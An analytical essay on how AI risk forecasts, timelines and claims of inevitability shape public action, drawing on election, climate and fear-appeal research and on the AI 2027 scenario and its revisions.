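More than 30% of Democrats expected a comfortable win for Hillary Clinton in 2016, when forecasters gave her chances between 70% and 99%. She lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. Westwood and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have kept enough of her supporters at home to matter. That is possible with margins so small, but we can't know how she would have done without the forecasts. A statistics blog post, *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), argues that polls can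 influence voters in many ways in a primary, where the candidates are similar and have no party labels, but much less in a general election between two opposing parties. By that argument, AI is closer to a primary, because Americans are not yet nearly as firmly divided over it as they are over their parties.

Elections are also a poor guide to AI because the probability of a catastrophe doesn't show how much people can do to prevent it. In an election, a single vote is more likely to matter when the race is close to 50:50, so the headline probability is some indication of whether a voter can make a difference. With a 50% risk of catastrophe, action might remove nearly all of the risk or none of it. The finding that people vote most when the odds are even therefore gives no reason to think that a 50% forecast about AI would prompt more action than a 20% one.

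The habit of rounding probabilities may carry over to AI forecasts. Westwood and colleagues point out that people tend to treat an 85% chance as a prediction that the thing will happen, and complain that the forecaster "got it wrong" if it doesn't. Someone who rounds Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance in this way would take it to mean that AI will not wipe out humanity, although he meant it as a warning.

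### Coming to approve of what seems likely

A forecast can also change how much people mind the outcome. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts from a supposed group of experts, then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable it would be for each candidate to become president. The forecasts ranged from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a win by the same margin for George W. Bush.

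Supporters of both parties tended to rate a candidate more highly when the experts expected him to win. Republicans rated Gore higher as his victory seemed more likely, and Bush lower as his seemed less likely. Democrats also rated Gore higher as his chances improved, but the rise in their ratings of Bush as his chances improved was small enough to be due to chance. People without a party showed no such trend, though they should have been the easiest to sway if the forecasts had worked simply by making people want to join the winning side.

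Kay and colleagues then told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and wanted a large decrease less when it was less likely. Small changes produced neither reaction, which fits the idea that people adjust their wishes only when they care about the result. The students always rated decreases above increases, and they did not come to like paying more.

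The researchers checked how a separate group of students understood the probabilities. When the probability went from 20% to 50%, the students' rating of how likely the change seemed rose only from 4.3 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. At 80% it rose to 6.0. Many listeners may therefore hardly notice the difference when forecasters argue over whether the risk from AI is 20% or 50%.

People approve of an expected change even more once it takes effect. Laurin (2018) reports three field studies of this in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. San Franciscans surveyed just after the city banned sales of plastic water bottles liked the ban better than those surveyed just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there remembered having smoked less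 in those places than they had reported earlier. Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency within three days of his first inauguration, including people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly on the day.

The Trump study followed the same people over time, which makes it more convincing than the comparison of two groups of San Franciscans. But speeches and news coverage accompanied the change of president, and the study had no comparison group that went without them. The size of the shift also varies by subject. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites Laurin's work and two American examples. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, while the Court's later decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

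If the same thing happens with AI, people who expect it to take over their work may start to emphasise its advantages, and opposition may weaken further once employers have installed the systems. The effect should be strongest among those with the most at stake. It is harder to imagine anyone seeing advantages in human extinction, so this effect probably matters more for changes in jobs, schools and government. Not everyone becomes more accepting, and Kay and colleagues note that other theories predict the reverse, with people wanting something more as it becomes less available. Neither they nor Laurin measured whether people who became more accepting also did less to resist.

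### Climate fatalism

Climate change resembles AI more closely than an election or a tuition bill does, because the danger is global, it plays out over years, and nobody can remove it alone. Campaigners have also long debated whether frightening forecasts make people give up. *I have no future*, an article on how to counter "climate doomism", argues that believing it is too late produces despair and undermines action, but it does not test that claim.

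A survey described in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) measured pessimism separately from fatalism. Fatalistic doubt meant agreeing that humans can't affect climate change because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Constructive doubt meant agreeing that most people are unwilling to act. People with constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, as were those with constructive hope, who thought humanity would rise to the occasion. The survey can't show whether these attitudes or the willingness to act came first, and people who already campaign have more opportunities than most to notice that others won't join them.

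An experiment in China comes closer to showing cause and effect. *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* reports that 181 students at Nanjing University read either a passage presenting climate change as intractable or a neutral description of environmental problems. They then rated how likely they were to do everyday things that help the climate, such as eating less meat. Those who read the first passage were more reluctant to act, averaging 3.48 on a seven-point scale of inaction, compared with 2.57 for the others. The difference, 0.73 standard deviations, is large for a single passage of text.

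The reported effect is probably too large to take at face value. The researchers had divided 198 volunteers evenly between the two groups, and of the 17 who did not return their questionnaires, 16 must have come from the group that read the neutral description. If the less keen students dropped out of that group, those who remained would look unusually willing. One of the reported spreads is also wider than the scale allows, so the paper contains at least one error. The researchers used "intractable" to mean that one person's actions cannot solve the problem, which is true of climate change and compatible with thinking that governments could solve it. The students may therefore have been waiting for others to act rather than feeling fatalistic.

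The results of the 63-country study by Vlasceanu and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information but appeared to reduce the work they did to have trees planted. Members of the team suggest in Scientific American that individual effort can seem futile when the stakes are so large. That would be the same problem the letter writer had, and it would not necessarily mean that people had given up on governments. Fatalism should have lowered support for policies, but gloomy messages had no effect on it.

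A frightening forecast can also fail because the audience feels manipulated. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed of ordinary and extreme climate headlines. A randomly chosen half first watched a video about emotional manipulation in the news. People who had not seen the video rated the extreme headlines 4.40 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.31. Those who found the extreme headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the climate, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived manipulation. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that campaigners should reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

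Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that feeling manipulated weakened people's intentions. The video led people to rate the extreme headlines 0.94 points more manipulative. If that feeling weakened intentions, the video should have lowered them by about 0.12 points. Intentions were instead slightly higher among people who had seen the video, at 3.32 compared with 3.28 among those who hadn't. A simpler explanation is that people who care little about the climate both dislike alarming headlines and plan to do less.

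The evidence that optimistic messages can make people complacent is at least as good. In the main experiment of Hornsey and Fielding (2016), *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, 431 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to reduce emissions than the pessimistic one did. It did not make them feel more capable of solving the problem, although advocates of optimistic messages had hoped it would. The equivalent for AI would be news that laboratories have made great progress on safety. Even if true, such news could reduce the pressure that helped to produce that progress.

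Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found that their respondents greatly underestimated how many people act to protect the climate. Those who learned the true figure became more willing to act themselves and more supportive of climate policies, and the effect was strongest among people sceptical about climate change. If people who wait were leaving the work to others, this news should have made them do less. The result suggests that they may instead be afraid of being the only ones who act. A forecaster who says that the public will never do anything about AI may therefore discourage people from acting.

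Sometimes people depend on a government to act. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* followed a citizens' panel learning what it would take to reach net zero emissions, and found that members tended to grow more pessimistic as they learned more. The researchers suggest that members distrusted the state but also recognised that nobody else could do the job, though they inferred this rather than asking members directly. Someone who thinks that only governments can restrain AI companies, and that governments won't, is in the same position, and more facts about the danger would not help them much.

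Commentators may also discourage people by explaining why nobody acts. A popular explanation for the slow response to climate change is that evolution left humans unable to care about distant, abstract threats. *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change* objects that this ignores how much people and societies differ. *Wired to fail?*, a randomised experiment planned for spring 2026, was designed to test whether the explanation itself does harm. Participants read about the supposed psychological barriers, about successful climate campaigns, or about something unrelated, then answered questions about fatalism, policy support and what they intended to do. The abstract for an August conference talk describes this design but gives no results. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered an American experiment on beliefs about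 society's long-term future that is due to run until January 2027. The claim that talk of inevitable failure causes failure is plausible, but it will remain poorly tested until results from such studies are available.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. In the earlier example, the risk was 60% without safety rules and 20% with them, and the forecaster published 40% because the rules had a 50% chance of being adopted. That figure was correct before publication, but publishing it can change the chance of the rules. If it alarms people and the chance rises to 80%, the risk falls to 28%. If it discourages them and the chance drops to 20%, the risk rises to 52%.

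A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction to the forecast. For example, if the chance of the rules being adopted always equaled the published risk, 43% would be the only number that stayed correct after publication. In practice, nobody can predict that reaction well enough to do this. A conditional forecast largely avoids the problem, because the risk is still 20% with the rules and 60% without them, whatever readers do.

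The difficulty also makes it hard to judge forecasters afterwards. If a warning leads to rules and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster looks like an alarmist. People can check a long series of hurricane or election forecasts against what happened, but they can't do that for a catastrophe that would end humanity.

Forecasts of people's own behavior are the most likely to be self-fulfilling. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. One always held $1. Participants were told that the other held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. But about 41% to 45% of participants took only the second box when they believed, wrongly, that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with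 15% to 26% when a random device had filled the box.

In three imagined everyday situations, such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction swayed people slightly more than an AI's did. In a further experiment of five rounds, the accuracy of the supposed predictions rose from 51% to 59%, although the system made the same prediction every round. Part of this rise was ordinary learning. When the system always predicted that people would take both boxes, the second box was always empty, and players gradually learned that the certain dollar was all they could get. But the box was empty because the system had predicted they would take both. Similarly, a company that ignores any safety agreement because it expects its rivals to do so gives those rivals the same reason to ignore it.

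Weather forecasts show that people can also act sensibly on a probability. Westwood and colleagues remark that few people would leave home without an umbrella if the forecast gave a 35% chance of rain. People have heard thousands of such forecasts and know roughly what 35% means. An umbrella is also cheap, and it keeps the person carrying it dry whatever the neighbours do. Flood and storm warnings share some of these advantages, since a family that leaves in time is safe even if its neighbours stay.

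Individuals can do little to protect themselves from most dangers of transformative AI. They can prepare for a change at work or learn to recognise a faked voice, and forecasts of those dangers may well prompt them to do so. But nobody can protect themselves alone from a system that has escaped human control. A forecast of that danger is more likely to lead to action if people can see what would lower the risk and have reason to think that others will help. It is more likely to discourage action if it gives a very low probability, which people may take to mean they are safe, or a very high one without offering an alternative.

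The same forecast can also affect listeners differently, because some have far more influence than others. The letter writer changed the risk by one part in 25 million. A prime minister who could raise the chance of the rules by 5 percentage points would lower the risk by 2 points, which is worth almost any amount of effort. An 86% forecast that leaves an ordinary voter feeling helpless could give that prime minister good reason to set aside other work for the rest of the week.

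## Forecasts about AI: dates, odds and claims of inevitability

Public forecasts about AI usually give a date for its arrival, put odds on a catastrophe, or claim that nobody can stop AI. All three are forms of predictive framing, which presents AI mainly as something that will happen rather than something people decide. Someone who believes that AI is unstoppable has very little left to decide, far less than someone who only believes a date.

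### What the listener still has to decide

People in the field call a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive a "timeline". In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes him in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, as a prominent supporter of very short timelines. Listeners who accept this forecast learn roughly how long there is to prepare. They don't learn whether this AI would be good or bad, or whether anyone should try to delay it, and a successful delay would make the date wrong.

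Some speakers instead give a date by which people must choose. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Such a deadline at least makes clear that people have a choice. But once the two years are up, listeners can only conclude that Aguirre was wrong or that it is too late, and neither conclusion encourages them to act.

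Odds can be given in numbers, like Hinton's 10% to 20%, or in words. In November 2026, thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* called it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 30% and another 3%, so both could agree with the sentence but disagree about the risk. Either way, listeners still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and find out elsewhere what would lower it.

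Calling AI inevitable implies that people can only decide how to adapt to it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a Senate hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send AI software around the world at the press of a button. That is a good reason to think no government can recall what is already public, but it doesn't show that nobody can stop companies from training more powerful models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips such as those Nvidia sells.

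### Inevitability claims in Congress and in manifestos

Dally's remark comes from one of six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the hearings and found senators talking similarly. Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI down as unfeasible. Blumenthal's forecast could also be self-fulfilling, since he was one of the people who could impose limits.

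However, the transcripts don't show why senators held their views. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not learn it from him. Blumenthal may have doubted that there would be a pause because he knew how his colleagues would vote, not because he thought the technology was unstoppable. He also supported some limits. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence. Leach also overstates the industry's dominance of the hearings. The analysis classes ten of 16 participants as industry representatives but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, and it lists Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as partly industry.

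Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI is unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules could hold it back. The two claims are compatible if the speakers mean that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and that American rules only affect whether Americans do it first. In that case the disagreement is about whether other countries, especially China, would agree to hold back too, which depends on diplomacy and isn't settled in advance.

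The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. It argues that such talk adds a "veneer of inevitability", by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, and gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands". The institute also doubted that AGI was close, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. AI has since advanced faster than most researchers expected, which weakens that part of the critique. The complaint about inevitability doesn't depend on how close AGI is, because a technology that is close can still be stopped.

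Campaigners and critics of the industry can sound fatalistic as well. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts by three authors who agree on little else and found determinism, the view that the future is already set, in all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presents catastrophe as nearly certain unless the world builds an "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance unless regulators interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harms to marginalised people, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

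"Determinism" describes these views only loosely, because each makes its prediction conditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this, and their more convincing objection is that each text offers only one way to avoid the outcome it predicts. A reader who thinks a global off switch is politically impossible will take MIRI's warning to mean that the outcome is inevitable, although MIRI meant it as a call to action.

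Claims that technological progress is inevitable are much older than today's AI companies. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace them to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the 1900s. Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that it was more certain that superhuman intelligence would arrive than how it would be built. The inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that every technology levels off, but argued that a faster-growing one then replaces it, a pattern he extends back to the Big Bang.

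Fisher and Severini argue that claims of inevitability rest on a theory of history, which machine learning experts are no better qualified to judge than anyone else. They contrast these claims with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more modest view that superintelligence was likely if it was technically possible and current trends continued. Progress since they wrote has made Bostrom's view more plausible, but it hasn't made superintelligence inevitable, because companies and governments can still choose to slow down. Fisher and Severini also think that belief in inevitability feeds a race, because anyone convinced that somebody will build a decisive technology has a reason to build it first.

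All four works analyse what speakers and writers said, and they show that some people who could restrain AI speak as if they couldn't. None measured how the public reacts, so they can't show that inevitability claims make people complacent.

### Whether to talk about dates at all

In 2025, people who were already worried about AI argued over how much attention to give forecast dates. A leader of the campaign for an indefinite pause thought they should talk less about timelines and more about calling their representatives. The campaigner argued that the danger had been too great and too close for at least two years, and that a good plan shouldn't depend on every new estimate. A pause would help whether AGI was two years away or ten. The campaigner had seen people give up promising projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones they could finish sooner. Another objection was that dates frighten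 newcomers without giving them anything to do, and lead everyone else to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it.

A critic replied that dates do affect decisions, because they bear on whether the current American administration will be in charge at the crucial moment, whether a student has time for a doctorate, and when donors should spend. Most people, including many who could take the most important actions, did not yet expect dramatic AI within the decade, but carefully argued forecasts had already persuaded some people in government to pay attention. The critic also thought a specific forecast can help people get past the vague feeling that "it's all inevitable", and noted that careful models sometimes give later dates than those rumoured in AI companies.

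The two mostly disagreed about whom to persuade. The campaigner wanted to reach the public first, expecting elites to listen once concern about AI was popular. The critic wanted a detailed case that would convince elites directly.

The available evidence on the general public favours the campaigner. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a message saying that AI would take many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three messages increased concern about unemployment, but not support for any policy.

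UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the dates tested, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. If so, an early date can fail to raise worry because people don't believe it. The survey ran in March 2024, and people who have since seen what AI can do might find an early date easier to believe. The messages were also about jobs, so the results may not apply to predicted dates for a catastrophe.

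### AI 2027 as a test case

The best-known dated forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), supports the critic's view that a specific scenario can reach people in power. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The story has one ending in which the companies slow down and another in which they race on and AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030. The forecast is therefore partly conditional, although its title gives a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything.

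Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on a report in *The Guardian*. Two months later, the administration published its plan for faster AI development. The remark is not evidence that the scenario influenced the plan. But Vance had evidently heard of a story in which racing leads to extinction, and his government still chose to race. Officials can therefore know about a forecast without acting on it as its writers hoped.

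The date also misled readers about what the forecasters believed. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year (the mode), and that their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when many of the possible dates are far in the future. One of the writers had tried to warn readers at the start by subtitling the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Ord notes that many news outlets still reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

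The forecasters have since revised their dates several times, for several different milestones.

| When the forecast appeared | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, with later medians |
| January 2026, as HotNews.ro reported it | AI that writes software on its own | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
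| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August and November revisions come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They changed their minds in November because of a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

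Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but doing so can look like weakness. In January, a HotNews.ro headline announced that the expert with the gloomy prediction had changed his mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of "substantial errors" in such news coverage. Anyone who read in January that the danger had receded, and then stopped following the subject, would now believe something that the forecasters no longer believe.

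### The forecasting record and the cost of a missed date

Most people who forecast AI progress in the past two years expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

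| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
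| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

*AI 2027* has done well by comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised the estimate to 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but Todd also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

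Over shorter periods, ordinary forecasters did well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that others underestimated the pace of progress favors his existing view, although he criticizes his own forecasts as well.

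The forecasting record covers AI's capabilities and revenue much better than it covers changes in society. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right. A company head who has been roughly right about the next model can still be wrong about how soon AI will transform the economy.

Forecasts that are too early and forecasts that are too late do different kinds of damage. If a speaker names 2027 as the date for AGI and it doesn't arrive, everyone will see the mistake when the year ends. In 2020, a landmark report by Ajeya Cotra put AGI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers about twenty years too late. No missed date embarrassed anyone in that case, but people who relied on the report may have put off preparing.

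Ord writes that academics may hope people will understand a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. They may also stop listening to everyone associated with the speaker. A dramatic date therefore brings attention to one person but may damage the credibility of many others. Ord expects *AI 2027* to face some of this backlash.

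People who study storm warnings call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and their evidence for it is mixed. Storm forecasts can also be checked within days, while people can argue for years about whether AGI has arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that claimed it already had. It is therefore still debatable how much trust forecasters lose when they get an AI date wrong. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people an old forecast that failed, along with the odds the forecaster gave, and asking how far they trust the forecaster's next warning.

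When a predicted date passes without AGI, a careful speaker probably loses more trust than they should. Suppose a listener has equal confidence in a forecaster and in a sceptic who gives AGI almost no chance of arriving by a certain year. If the year passes without AGI, then by Bayes' rule the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 47% if the forecaster had said 10%, and to 9% if the forecaster had said 90%. But listeners may remember the year and forget the percentage, in which case a forecaster who said 10% will lose about as much trust as one who said 90%.

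### Which date to lead with

A forecaster who thinks AI could arrive in any of several decades has to choose what to put in the headline. Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast, made before the November revision, of when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table lists several honest headlines for that forecast and the loss of trust for each, calculated as in the example above.

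| Headline | Chance that the date passes without such AI, if the forecast is right | Confidence that should remain, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2027 | 90% | 47% |
| Most likely year is 2028 | 73% | 42% |
| Even odds by 2030 | 50% | 33% |
| 90% chance by some year after 2050 | 10% | 9% |

Journalists and forecasters usually lead with the median, here 2030. It is easy to compare with other people's medians, but it hides how uncertain the forecaster is. Ord points out that nearly everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five, while Kokotajlo meant that it could be one year or more than 25. A median can also encourage people to plan as if the event won't happen before that date, although the forecaster by definition gives a 50% chance that it will.

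*AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues for leading with the year by which the chance reaches 10%, and treating that year as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence. The post put that year at 2026, which is almost over. It argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, nobody would plan around the year when the chance reached 50%. People think about fire insurance the same way, and the approach makes sense for an irreversible danger.

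Commenters objected that the post's figure came from a forecasting question about four tests, including school mathematics and an old video game, and that a system could pass them without being dangerous. The author replied that a single system had to pass all four, so it would have to be fairly general. Even so, a system that passed them would not necessarily threaten humanity.

An early date is also likely to make a speaker look wrong repeatedly. If the chance is 10% every year, a speaker who says so each January has a 59% chance of giving five warnings in a row without anything happening. All five warnings would have been correct, but an audience that has heard them may not listen to a sixth.

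Ord prefers to give a broad range of dates because it is much less likely to embarrass the speaker and describes expert opinion better than any single year. His own range for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned is three to 100 years, with a median of 2038. But he imagines a smart policymaker replying, "Oh, so you are saying you have no idea when it will happen". He also worries that ministers will pick whichever year in the range suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

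Giving the range together with the early date avoids some of these problems. A speaker could say that there is a one in ten chance of transformative AI by the end of next year, that it may also take decades, and that a sensible plan has to work in both cases. thezvi likewise rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if AI takes longer. The speaker can then use the early date as a reason to start now without promising that anything will happen by then.

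None of these headlines mentions what people could do about the date. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues appeared under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their text adds an important condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and calls for a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. Someone who sees only the title learns about neither. As a conditional forecast, it could read:

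*If the leading companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, they will probably have AI that can replace their own researchers in 2027, before they know how to make it safe. If they pause or slow down substantially, it will arrive later and they will have more time to solve that problem. An international agreement could stop others from racing ahead in the meantime.*

This version keeps the forecasters' date and their reason for alarm, but makes clear that the date depends on what companies and governments do. To complete it, the forecasters would have to estimate how long a pause would delay such AI and how much the extra time would reduce the danger. This version would also keep them from looking like alarmists if companies slow down and 2027 passes without incident.

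## Fear, hope and the belief that something can be done

A conditional forecast shows that the outcome depends on what people do, but listeners may still doubt that they can do anything useful. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for the belief that something can be done. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would work, self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed with it. A smoker who knows that quitting lowers the risk of cancer, but has failed to quit six times, may have response efficacy without self-efficacy.

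These beliefs matter especially for fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades without agreeing on whether they work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics argue that frightened people become defensive. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are also fear appeals, and people who worry about AI now disagree about whether such warnings work.

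### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applied the model to environmental and technological hazards.

In the model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they give it no further thought. In 1988, for example, the US government advised 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded. They underestimated how harmful radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average.

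Listeners who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, meaning whether they can avert the threat. If they think they can, they deal with the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If they think they can't, they deal with their fear instead. They may refuse to think about the subject, deny that the danger is real, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. The perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines which kind of response they have.

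The model also implies that a message can be too frightening for a particular listener. Suppose someone rates efficacy at 5 out of 10. A message that raises the perceived threat from 2 to 4 makes this person more willing to act, but one that raises it to 7 makes them give up. Someone who rates efficacy at 9 becomes steadily more willing to act as the threat rises from 2 to 7. Witte calls the point at which threat overtakes efficacy the critical point, and wrote in 1995 that nobody had explored it. It is hard to locate in advance because threat and efficacy have no obvious common scale. That makes the model difficult to refute, since one can always say afterwards that a failed message passed the critical point.

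The table shows how the model would apply to an invented warning about AI: "Companies may soon build AI that nobody can control, and it could kill everyone, including you." It follows a listener who believes the warning and then hears one of two endings.

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | "The companies won't stop, and no government can make them." | "Governments can require proof of safety first, and they act when enough voters insist." |
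| Judgement of the threat | Terrible, and it could happen to me | Terrible, and it could happen to me |
| Judgement of efficacy | Nothing would work | Rules could work, and people like me could help to get them |
| Response | Changes the subject, or decides that the speaker is a crank | Supports the rules and looks for a way to help |

A listener who thinks the warning is science fiction will ignore it, whether the speaker goes on to say that something can be done or that little can. If the speaker stops after the warning, people fall back on what they already believe. Someone who thinks politicians never stand up to technology companies will conclude that little can be done.

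Witte's closest example is nuclear power, which many people find frightening and feel unable to do anything about. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured the public that their own reactors were safe. But only 11% of people polled near two French nuclear power stations wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of radioactivity. Witte concludes that officials had talked about the threat when people wanted to hear about efficacy.

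Witte's treatment of nuclear power also shows where the model fits politics badly. It lists angry protests by a reactor's neighbours, alongside denial and avoidance, as a way of managing fear. Anger at an anti-smoking advertisement distracts a smoker from quitting, but a protest may be the most practical way for people who live near a reactor to get it closed or made safer. A researcher who applied the model to AI and counted protest as a defensive reaction could therefore record a campaign's success as a failure.

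### What fear appeals do on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none at all, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. With a shift of that size, the average person who saw the message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

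| Fear appeals | Samples | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
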